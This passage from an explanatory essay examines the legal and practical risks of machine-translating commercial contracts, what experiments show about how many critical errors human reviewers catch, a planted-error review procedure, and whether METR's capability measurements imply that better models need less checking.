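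Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026), as well as in asylum decisions and the courts. It doesn't include translating commercial contracts, so the postponement makes no difference to the buyer, who would not have had a right to human review under Article 14 anyway.

Even in the sensitive fields, the Act may treat translation as low-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, unless they profile people. Recital 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the "translation of initial documents" as an example, because such a system has very little influence on the later assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

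That reasoning is sound if the official making the assessment can read the original. Otherwise they have no way to find a translation error, and the decision may depend on it. In Carlos's case, the court received a form with reversed sentences, and a human decision at the end of the process was no protection. A public authority that uses translation software in this way should therefore not treat the exemption as a reason to skip review.

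### Providers' terms

Companies that sell AI services restrict some high-stakes uses. In the early days of ChatGPT, TRT World reported that OpenAI's policies ruled out high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies are less strict, in that they prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including legal matters, without human review.

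This policy probably doesn't stop a buyer from using ChatGPT to translate a contract, because the buyer still reads the translation and decides whether to sign. It would matter more to a company whose software translated incoming contracts and accepted them automatically. Such a policy is a condition of using the service and doesn't entitle the customer to a review by the provider.

The terms also limit what a customer can recover. Providers commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap their liability. In 2025, OpenAI's standard consumer terms outside Europe set the cap at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if a mistranslated clause cost them $200,000. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and some countries don't enforce such caps against consumers, but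 in general the company should assume that it will bear all of L itself.

Confidentiality matters even for a text that needs no review. Boulanger warns that many free translation tools are not secure enough for sensitive legal documents. A supply contract often requires the parties to keep its terms secret, and pasting it into such a tool could breach that requirement.

### Who pays for an error

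A buyer who made the translation for their own use and signed the German contract normally bears the loss from any errors in the translation. This can change if the supplier provided the English translation. In many legal systems, a person who signs a contract because of the other side's false statement can claim compensation or withdraw. Such a claim is harder to make if a note says the English text is "for information only" or a clause gives priority to the German version.

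A supplier is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software it used. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The case wasn't about translation and doesn't bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for a machine-translated contract.

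The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help the buyer's company much either. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, property damage or the destruction of data. A company that loses a warranty claim because of a mistranslation has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

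The buyer has a better chance of compensation if a professional reviews the translation. A translator who agrees to compare every clause and misses a reversed obligation may have to pay compensation for failing to take reasonable care. Under ISO 17100, an agency that passes the work to a freelancer stays fully responsible for meeting the standard's requirements. A lawyer who advises on the contract is responsible for that advice but may exclude the translation's accuracy from it, so the buyer should ask whether it is covered.

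A claim against the reviewer is worth only what the reviewer can pay. Before ordering a review of a clause that could cost €200,000, the buyer should find out whether the reviewer's terms cap liability and whether the reviewer has professional indemnity insurance for at least that amount.

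## Making the human review find the errors

Reviewers miss errors, just as software does, so a contract that a person has checked can still contain a critical one. If each clause has a chance p of a critical error, and the reviewer catches a share r of those errors, the chance that a contract of n clauses still contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − r))^n

For the supply contract, with 200 clauses and an error rate of 0.5%, review at the assumed catch rate of 70% lowers this chance from 63% to about 26%. A second reviewer who is equally good, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, lowers it to about 9%. Other catch rates give quite different results:

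| Share of critical errors that each reviewer catches | Chance that an error remains after one reviewer | Chance after two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 43% | 27% |
| 60% | 33% | 15% |
| 70% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

The two lowest catch rates in the table are ones that professional translators achieved in an experiment called QE4PE.

If the reviewer reads the whole contract and finds nothing wrong, the chance that an error remains is still 26% if errors are independent, because the absence of errors the reviewer would notice is no evidence about the ones they would miss. If errors cluster, finding none is slightly reassuring, because it makes the contract more likely to be an easy one to translate.

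### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Two reviewers rarely miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose three quarters of critical errors are easy and the rest are hard, and any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. Out of 100 errors, a reviewer then misses about 30, of which 22 or 23 are hard. An equally good second reviewer catches only about nine of those 30, so the chance that the contract still contains an error falls from 26% to 19%. If the reviewers missed errors independently, it would fall to 9%.

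Reviewers can also rely on each other to catch errors. Someone who receives a translation with a colleague's corrections may assume that the unmarked clauses are fine. A reviewer who knows that a lawyer will read the text next may leave the difficult clauses to the lawyer.

A second review finds many errors that the first one missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in translated news, then went through a set of existing marks, adding, changing or deleting them. When the marks were a colleague's, they added 55% to 59% as many errors as the colleague had found, so the colleague had found less than two thirds of the errors that either of them marked. When the marks were their own, they added 30% to 41%. A company that can't afford a second reviewer could therefore ask the first one to go through the contract again, though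 a different person would probably find more.

The second check is more useful if it is a different kind of check from the first. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compared corrections by people with corrections by a language model and found that their strengths were complementary. A company could therefore combine a translator with a lawyer, or a person with software.

### The QE4PE experiment

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting suspicious words helps professional translators correct a machine translation. A neural network translated English medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian and Dutch. The main test had 325 passages, with about 6,800 English words in total. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the translations, for example by removing a negation, swapping two numbers or corrupting an acronym.

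Of the 42 translators in the study, 24 corrected the texts in the main test. Six others had edited the same texts beforehand, to provide one set of highlights, and the remaining 12 graded the results. The 24 worked under four conditions, with three Italian and three Dutch translators in each:

- no highlights
- "oracle" highlights, on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
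- unsupervised highlights, on words where the translation model itself seemed uncertain
- supervised highlights, from the quality estimation program XCOMET

The table shows how many of the planted errors the highlights covered and how many the translators corrected. The last column comes from a random sample of 148 passages, in which the graders marked every error they could find. Before editing, the sample contained 94 major errors across the two languages.

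| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 43 |
| Oracle | 65% | 63% | 38 |
| Unsupervised | 100% | 60% | 60 |
| Supervised | 62% | 60% | 58 |

Sarti and colleagues report that translators without highlights corrected 44% of the critical errors, and that those with highlights edited 16–20 percentage points more, an improvement of more than a third. But each condition had only six translators, so one or two unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.

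Translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors in the text than translators with none, though the results varied widely between languages. With unsupervised highlights, the Italian translators left 42 major errors, compared with 19 without highlights, while the Dutch translators left 18, compared with 24. The benefit for planted errors may therefore not extend to the errors that translation software makes by itself.

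Highlighting an error did not ensure that anyone corrected it. The unsupervised highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators left 40% of them uncorrected. One planted error removed the word "no" from a sentence about significant differences between patients, much like dropping *nicht* from the liability clause. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected it, compared with two of the six with unsupervised highlights.

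Some errors defeated nearly everyone. Without highlights, none of the six translators corrected any of three wrong acronyms, and only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers. These results also give a rough measure of independence. The six translators missed 56% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, any two of them would both have missed about 32%, but averaging over all possible pairs gives 39%. A second translator would have caught about 30% of what the first one missed, rather than 44%. (Some of these pairs combine an Italian and a Dutch translator, who worked on different translations of the same English text.)

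Most of the translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One described them as "more of an eye distraction". Many translators worked more slowly with highlights on the medical texts but faster on the social media posts.

Other users have liked such help more. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested an editing program with 12 volunteers and found that error suggestions reduced the mental effort they reported, compared with working in a spreadsheet. The test did not measure how many errors the volunteers caught. The translators in QE4PE seem to have caught more planted errors without noticing any benefit, so a company shouldn't judge a review tool by asking reviewers whether it helps.

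### What specialists and translators left uncorrected

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected machine translations of scientific abstracts from English into French. The abstracts were about natural language processing, the field that includes machine translation. One group was made up of 16 researchers in that field. The other was made up of four people the study calls "translators", though they were drawn from translators, linguists, and teachers and students of translation.

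DeepL, Systran and eTranslation produced the translations. The machine translations averaged 61.7 on a scale where 100 means no errors. DeepL scored highest and eTranslation lowest. The translators' corrections raised the average to 77.9, and the researchers' corrections raised it to 87.2.

The researchers who ran the study also traced what happened to each error in 24 machine translations that both groups had corrected:

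| | Subject specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors added to correct text | 33 | 26 |

Besides knowing the subject, the specialists worked on their own papers where possible, so they already knew what the text should mean. A buyer's reviewer doesn't have that advantage, so a 72% catch rate is probably too high to expect for a contract. The percentages also cover errors of every severity, so they don't measure the catch rate for critical errors.

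After correction, translators left 2.6 terminology errors per text, compared with 1.6 for the specialists. But a larger share of the specialists' remaining errors concerned the transfer of meaning, such as omissions. Reviewing a contract requires both knowledge of legal terminology, to catch a mistranslation of *Rücktritt*, and skill in comparing two texts, to catch a missing sentence. All the remaining critical errors were in one text by one translator, so a group's average catch rate can be a poor guide to how well the reviewer of a particular contract will do.

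### Comparing the translation with the original

Someone who reads only the translation can correct the errors that make it read badly, which used to be most of them. *Empirical studies of revision*, a 2007 review by the translator Brian Mossop, describes an experiment by Krings in which people corrected machine translations into German without seeing the English originals and fixed almost 80% of the errors. The software predated neural networks, and its mistakes were often obvious.

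Reading without the original works much worse when the translation is fluent. In an experiment on human translations by Louise Brunette and colleagues, which *Empirical studies of revision* also covers, revisers working into French without the original corrected 81 errors, missed 890 and introduced 89, so they added more errors than they removed. When they compared the texts, they missed fewer errors (727) but introduced more new ones (113). Comparison was clearly better overall, but still far from reliable. An article from the American Translators Association explains that new errors can arise when someone tidies a clumsy sentence without seeing the original, because the change may alter its meaning.

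A reviser may not use both texts equally, even with both on the screen. Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară (2019), in *Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process*, asked 11 translators and trainees to correct an English translation of a French financial report. Six worked in silence and corrected 37% of the accuracy errors and 61% of the style errors. The other five could have a computer voice read the French aloud, and they corrected 66% of the accuracy errors and 70% of the style errors. Some of them said that the voice drew their attention back to the original. The study is too small to establish the size of the effect, since it covered one text of about 300 words with ten accuracy errors. But listening to the original is easy to try, and it seems to help most with accuracy errors, which matter most in a contract.

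The order of reading may matter too. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, recorded nine students and recent graduates as they revised a Danish translation of a Spanish advertisement that contained 45 errors. Those who noticed the most errors all began with the translation, and those who began with the original noticed the fewest, possibly because a reader who already knows what a sentence should mean tends to find that meaning in the translation. But a reader who begins with the translation can miss a sentence that was left out, so with a contract they also have to check that every sentence of the original has a counterpart.

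### Automation bias

Reviewers who trust a machine's output too much may follow a wrong suggestion, such as by changing a correct clause because software flagged it. They may also miss an error because the software did not flag it.

Riley and colleagues found some evidence that reviewers trust existing error marks too much. They added false marks to two documents, each labelling one or two correct words as a major error. The translators who reviewed the documents left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese into English and 25% for English into German. One translator left 79%. Nobody had told the translators whether a person or a program had made the marks, so the experiment measured trust in earlier work in general, but a reviewer who sees flags from a detector is in a similar position.

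In QE4PE, some translators may have overlooked an error because software had not flagged it. All six translators who worked without highlights removed a planted addition from one text. Only three of the six who worked with supervised highlights, which did not mark the addition, removed it. This may have been chance, because it was a single error and the same highlights also failed to mark two wrong acronyms, which translators using them corrected more often than those without highlights.

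Experiments in other fields show the effect more clearly. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events but sometimes failed to. They responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events.

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%.

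A post-editor starts with a suggestion for the whole translation. Someone translating *Dem Käufer erstattet der Lieferant die Kosten* from scratch has to work out who pays, but a post-editor who first reads the mistranslation "The buyer reimburses the supplier" already has an answer, and the nouns in the German seem to match it.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

People are worse at finding things they seldom encounter. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task that resembled screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers became used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

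Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Contract review is closer to the hospital's ordinary work, because critical errors are rare. QE4PE planted a critical error in one passage in 25, and the passages also had many ordinary errors. In the example contract, only one clause in 200 has a critical error, so a reviewer might read the equivalent of a whole contract before finding one. If rarity affects reviewers as it affected the radiologists, they will catch a smaller share of critical errors than the experiments suggest. Reading clauses is a different task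 from searching images, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Reviewers can miss more errors in long sessions. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They began to miss more of these jumps within the first half hour.

### Whether required review gives false assurance

If reviewers miss so much, requiring a human to check every translation may do harm by making people trust the translations too much. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument about government algorithms in 2022 after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make faulty software easier to adopt and shift the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

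The argument applies quite well to translation. The US health-care rule and the ISO standards specify who must check a translation, but not how many errors that person must find. The Wikipedia translators who published invented citations were responsible for checking the software's drafts. A translated contract marked "reviewed by a qualified translator" could still have a 26% chance of containing a critical error, or 43% if the reviewer performs like the QE4PE translators who worked without highlights, but a buyer may assume it has none.

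A poor review is still better than none, as long as the buyer behaves the same way with or without it. Even at a catch rate of 44%, review lowers the chance of a remaining critical error from 63% to 43%. But suppose the buyer would otherwise have emailed the supplier a plain-English summary of the ten most important clauses and asked for confirmation. If they skip that email because the contract has been reviewed, they could end up less safe than with no review.

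Another argument for mandatory review is that it makes someone responsible. A translator who has agreed to compare every clause has a reason to be careful and may have insurance that covers mistakes. This helps the buyer, but it compensates for some errors rather than preventing them, and a reviewer given ten minutes to check 200 clauses can be blamed for an error they had no chance to find.

Green wants agencies to justify using the software and to show that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. This seems the best answer for contracts too. Requiring a review is worthwhile if someone measures how many errors the reviewers catch and reports the result to the people who rely on the translation. Without that measurement, the company should treat the review as reducing the risk by an unknown amount.

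### A working procedure

A company could organise the review of a German supply contract like this:

1. Choose a reviewer who reads both languages well and knows the law that governs the contract. If nobody has all these skills, a translator should compare the texts and a lawyer should check the legal terms. They should work separately at first, so that neither relies on the other's marks.

2. Plant about ten critical errors in a copy of the machine translation, and keep a list of them. They should include the kinds that reviewers find hard, such as a missing negation, swapped parties or a misplaced exception. The reviewer should know that the text contains planted errors, but not where or how many. This measures the catch rate and also makes errors less rare. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

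3. Compare the texts clause by clause. The reviewer reads the translated clause and notes who must do what, by when, for how much, and what happens after a breach. Then they read the German, or listen to it, and check each of these points. They also check that every German sentence has a counterpart in the translation.

4. Correct critical errors before style. The reviewer should finish this comparison for the whole contract before improving any wording. If time runs out, the contract may then contain "storehouse" for "warehouse", but it is less likely to have the wrong party paying.

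5. Show the software's flags only after the reviewer has judged a clause without them. The reviewer then looks again at every flagged clause. This should limit automation bias while keeping the benefit of the flags, although Sarti and colleagues did not test this order.

6. Limit how much the reviewer reads in a day and in one sitting. Ciobanu and colleagues treat about 5,000 words a day as a normal professional pace, so an 8,000-word contract would take more than a day and a half. Breaks every half hour or so are a sensible precaution. The evidence for a particular speed limit is weak, since Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality, so the company should adjust the limit if the catch rate falls.

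7. Record every change, with the original clause, the machine's version, the reviewer's version, the severity of the error and the reason for the change. A second person should compare the changed clauses with the German, because reviewers introduce errors too. If the reviewer changed 30 of the 200 clauses, this is a fairly small job.

8. Remove the planted errors, including those the reviewer missed, by restoring the machine's version of each affected clause. The reviewer then checks those clauses again, since the restored text may contain an error of its own.

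9. Estimate what remains. If the reviewer found seven of the ten planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The company should therefore combine results from several contracts. With 70 out of 100 planted errors found, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. If the reviewer also found two real critical errors, the contract probably had about 2 / 0.7, or roughly three, so one may still be there. The company should then order a second review from someone else, starting with the clauses where an error would cost the most.

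## Whether more capable models need less checking

As translation software improves, a company that pays people to review its translated contracts will eventually ask whether it still has to. Some experts expect serious errors to persist as long as the software learns from examples. Others think errors are becoming rare enough that people can stop checking many kinds of text.

### The case that errors will persist

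François Yvon, who studies machine translation at the CNRS, France's national research centre, doubts that the technology can become fully reliable while it rests on probabilities. According to Realtid, he told the BBC that being probably right is not the same as being right. He expects future systems to combine several models; in Таралеж's account, one would translate, a second would look for errors and a third would propose a better version. But Yvon thinks the real breakthrough will come only when systems can also show when they are unsure.

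A program that picks the most probable word could be right every time, so Yvon's point about probabilities doesn't establish a minimum error rate. Google Translate used a very large probabilistic language model in 2007, according to an article from the University of Edinburgh, and translations have improved greatly since then on the same principle. Yvon is right that the method doesn't guarantee a correct clause, but a buyer could manage without a guarantee if critical errors were rare enough. For a 95% chance of a contract with no critical errors, the rate would have to be about one in 3,900 clauses. Yvon's demand for software that marks uncertain translations is more useful, since a reviewer could then go straight to those clauses.

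Marcus's 2018 claim about approximation concerned deep learning in general. Later that year, he gave a different reason in an essay for Nautilus. Ordinary software manipulates symbols according to rules. A program with the rule y = x + 2 gives the right answer for every x, including numbers nobody has tried, whereas a neural network needs many examples to approximate the rule. Marcus therefore wanted to combine the two methods. He conceded that nobody had formally proved what deep learning could not do. The theorems on worst-case error and hallucination came later, and they don't give an error rate for contracts either.

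Translation software with a rule-based number check is a small example of the combination Marcus wanted. A rule that correctly converts 04.03.2027 to 4 March will also convert every other German date correctly. But nobody has written rules that can identify which party an exception protects, and Marcus wrote that symbols alone would not be enough.

### The case for less checking

Zimmerman, whose organisation translates Wikipedia articles, bases his optimism on experience. Two or three years ago, he told the BBC, editors had to rework much of the machine's text, but now it often needs almost no changes of style. Bence Patat, a Hungarian literary translator, makes a similar point about contracts in Világgazdaság's *A nagy AI-sztori* (2026). He expects AI to become more and more reliable on well-structured texts because it learns from so many earlier ones. (He also translates from Faroese,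 and finds that models become less dependable when a language has little text to learn from.)

Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) says translation quality has improved fantastically "by any measure", but that evaluating models is "as unsolved as ever". Both can be true because almost any test will show that average quality has risen a lot, but few tests count critical errors.

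The best argument for less checking applies to any system. Human translators also make critical errors, as the three sworn translators did with the warranty clause. We rely on good translators because of their record, without proof that they cannot fail. If software had a lower measured rate of critical errors than a translator whose work nobody checks, it would be inconsistent to demand review only for the software.

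This seems right in principle, and Yvon could accept it, since he denies only that the software can be fully reliable. In practice, it is unclear whether anyone can show that the rate is low enough before the software changes again.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI progress distinguish what a model can do from how reliably it does it. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, gives AI agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. Both lengths are measured by the human's working time, and the model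 is usually several times faster.

METR reports these horizons for two models from Anthropic:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. It reached an 80% success rate only on tasks about one-eleventh as long.

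METR finds the horizons by fitting a curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human's time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58. Extending its curve to 99% success gives tasks of about seven seconds. For Mythos Preview, taking 16 hours as its 50% horizon, the result is about four minutes.

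These last two figures are calculated, not measured. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation shows only how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

Dependability seems to be improving along with capability, though from a much lower level. In the table, the 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold from Opus to Mythos, while the 50% horizon grew at least threefold. The comparison is rough, because the Opus figures come from METR's original set of tasks and the Mythos figures from a larger one. But METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates.

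### How fast errors might fall

Doubling a model's time horizon may cut its mistakes by less than half. For a task of length t much shorter than the horizon h, the formula gives a failure rate of about (t/h)^k, so doubling h multiplies the failure rate by 1/2^k. That removes a third of the failures with the k for Opus 4.5, and 44% with the k for Mythos Preview.

Suppose critical errors in contracts fell at the same pace, starting from one clause in 200. For 95% of 200-clause contracts to have no critical error, the rate would have to fall to one clause in 3,900, which would take between five and seven doublings. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. The software would therefore reach that rate in about two years at the faster pace, or three to four years at the slower one.

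Nobody has shown that translation follows this curve, so the dates are not a forecast. But under these assumptions, a model could become 30 times as capable by METR's measure and still leave a critical error in more than 5% of contracts.

### What happens when a model tries again

METR runs each task six times, which shows whether a model fails at random or keeps failing on the same tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

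If the tasks with varying results failed half the time, two thirds of the failures in any one run came from tasks that the model never completed. Trying again would not have helped with those. (Six runs are few, though. A task with a 10% chance of success would still fail all six times more than half the time.)

Comparing several translations of a contract won't reveal a mistake that appears in all of them, however capable the model is.

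### Why coding is only indirect evidence about contracts

METR's estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

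Uncertainty about long tasks matters little here, because translating a contract is mostly a series of short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, translating 200 clauses is closer to 200 tasks of a few minutes each than to one long task, although defined terms connect the clauses. A model that can do a 16-hour programming task may still mistranslate one of the clauses.

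A bigger problem is that METR's tasks differ from contract translation. They have clear instructions, and software can score the results. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again, but no such test exists for whether a translated clause still makes the right party pay. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons differed widely.

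In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR itself admits very few of its tasks penalize single mistakes, whereas a single mistake in a translated contract can have serious consequences. He also claims that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That goes too far, because giving successive models the same tasks does show whether they are improving at that kind of work.

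METR has since tried to cover less tidy work. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

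This is partly because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but doing so is much harder when success is a matter of judgment. Translating a contract involves both kinds of work. A program can check that *1.500 Tonnen* became 1,500 tonnes, but someone has to judge whether *Gegenleistung* is an acceptable translation of "consideration". We should therefore expect faster progress on errors that a program can detect than on those that require judgment.

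Data from ordinary work also suggest caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam analyses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He estimates that the length of task AI completes with 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied.

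The 16 minutes include Naam's own upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Another possible explanation for the slow growth is that people give harder work to a better model, so its success rate stays flat even though it has improved. Similarly, a company with better translation software could start using it for more complicated contracts, and the error rate it sees may not fall at all.

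### Why the remaining errors are harder to notice

Carol Bereuter, the medical translator who found "milli" in place of "micro", thinks better software has made errors harder to notice, because faulty sentences no longer sound odd.

Improvement can also leave the reviewer with a harder set of errors. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. The old model makes 75 easy errors and 25 hard ones over many contracts. A new model makes only 25 easy errors but just as many hard ones:

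| | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| New model, same reviewer | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| New model, less alert reviewer | 50 | 19 | 31 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but the number left after review falls only from 30 to 25. The reviewer is working just as well as before but now catches only 50% of the errors, down from 70%.

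In the last row, the reviewer has also become less alert because errors are rarer, as happened to the radiologists who saw few cancers. The reviewer now catches 70% of easy errors and 5% of hard ones, and the finished contracts contain slightly more errors than with the old model. These numbers are invented, and a real model could easily improve enough to outweigh this effect. But a company can't assume that halving the software's errors will halve the errors in its signed contracts. It has to measure the reviewer's catch rate again, using planted errors as subtle as the new model's.

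An unnoticed error can also spread. Zimmerman worries that a mistake in an encyclopedia could survive for years while journalists and other AI systems repeat it. A company that copies an old translated clause into new contracts runs the same risk.

### Testing a new model

When the provider releases a new model, the company should retranslate its existing test clauses with the same request, glossary and settings. Annotators should mark the new translations without knowing which model produced them. If they re-mark some of the old translations at the same time, the company can tell whether the annotators have become stricter or more lenient.

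The company should then compare the critical errors clause by clause. Suppose the results for 600 clauses are:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 596 | 1 |
| Old model wrong | 2 | 1 |

The total has fallen from three errors to two, but the new model mistranslates a clause that the old one translated correctly. If that clause limits liability and the two clauses it fixed concern progress reports, switching models may have made the contracts more dangerous.

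Three errors are too few to show which model is better. Even if the new model had corrected all three and added none, that would be weak evidence. When two models are equally good, a clause that only one of them gets wrong is equally likely to be either model's error, so three such clauses would all favour the new model by chance one time in eight. Five would do so one time in 32, but at an error rate of 0.5% the company would need about 1,000 clauses to find five errors by the old model.

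A test comparing a new model with an old one needs clauses that the old model translated correctly as well as clauses it got wrong. Testing only the clauses it got wrong shows whether known problems have gone away, but it makes any new model look like an improvement, because the old model scores zero on those clauses by design.

Annotators should also look for new kinds of error. A more fluent model might make a deliberately vague clause clear, or "correct" what looks like a mistake in the original. Annotators would miss both errors if they checked only for the old model's faults. Any error detector also needs to be tested again on the new model.

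The company can watch for unannounced model changes by translating the same 50 clauses every month. If the wording changes in far more clauses than usual, the company should run the full test.

### Reducing review one type of clause at a time

If the new model does well, the company should first reduce review for a type of clause in which an error would cost little. If it dropped several types at once and problems followed, it would be harder to tell which decision was wrong. Using the earlier assumptions, in which review costs €5 a clause and catches 70% of critical errors, we can calculate how much evidence each type needs:

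| Type of clause | Loss from an error | Review stops paying below this error rate | Clauses without an error needed to show it | Clauses the company signs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | €200 | 3.6% | 84 | 7,500 |
| Delivery, inspection and notices | €5,000 | 0.14% | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Liability, price and termination | €200,000 | 0.0036% | 84,000 | 500 |

The routine clauses could go unreviewed even with the old model. For delivery, inspection and notices, the company would need just over a year of contracts without a single critical error. For liability, price and termination, it would need 168 years. (These figures assume that errors are independent and that the annotators miss none, so the real requirements are higher.)

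A better model therefore reduces review mainly for the middle group, and the company may struggle to show that even this reduction is safe before it switches to the next model. Two of the models METR measured, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out only two months apart. If the company switches models every few months, it has to start collecting evidence again each time, although it can give some weight to the previous model's results.

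The company should keep checking a random 10% of the clauses it no longer routinely reviews. If the check finds a critical error, a person should review every clause of that type again until the company knows the cause.
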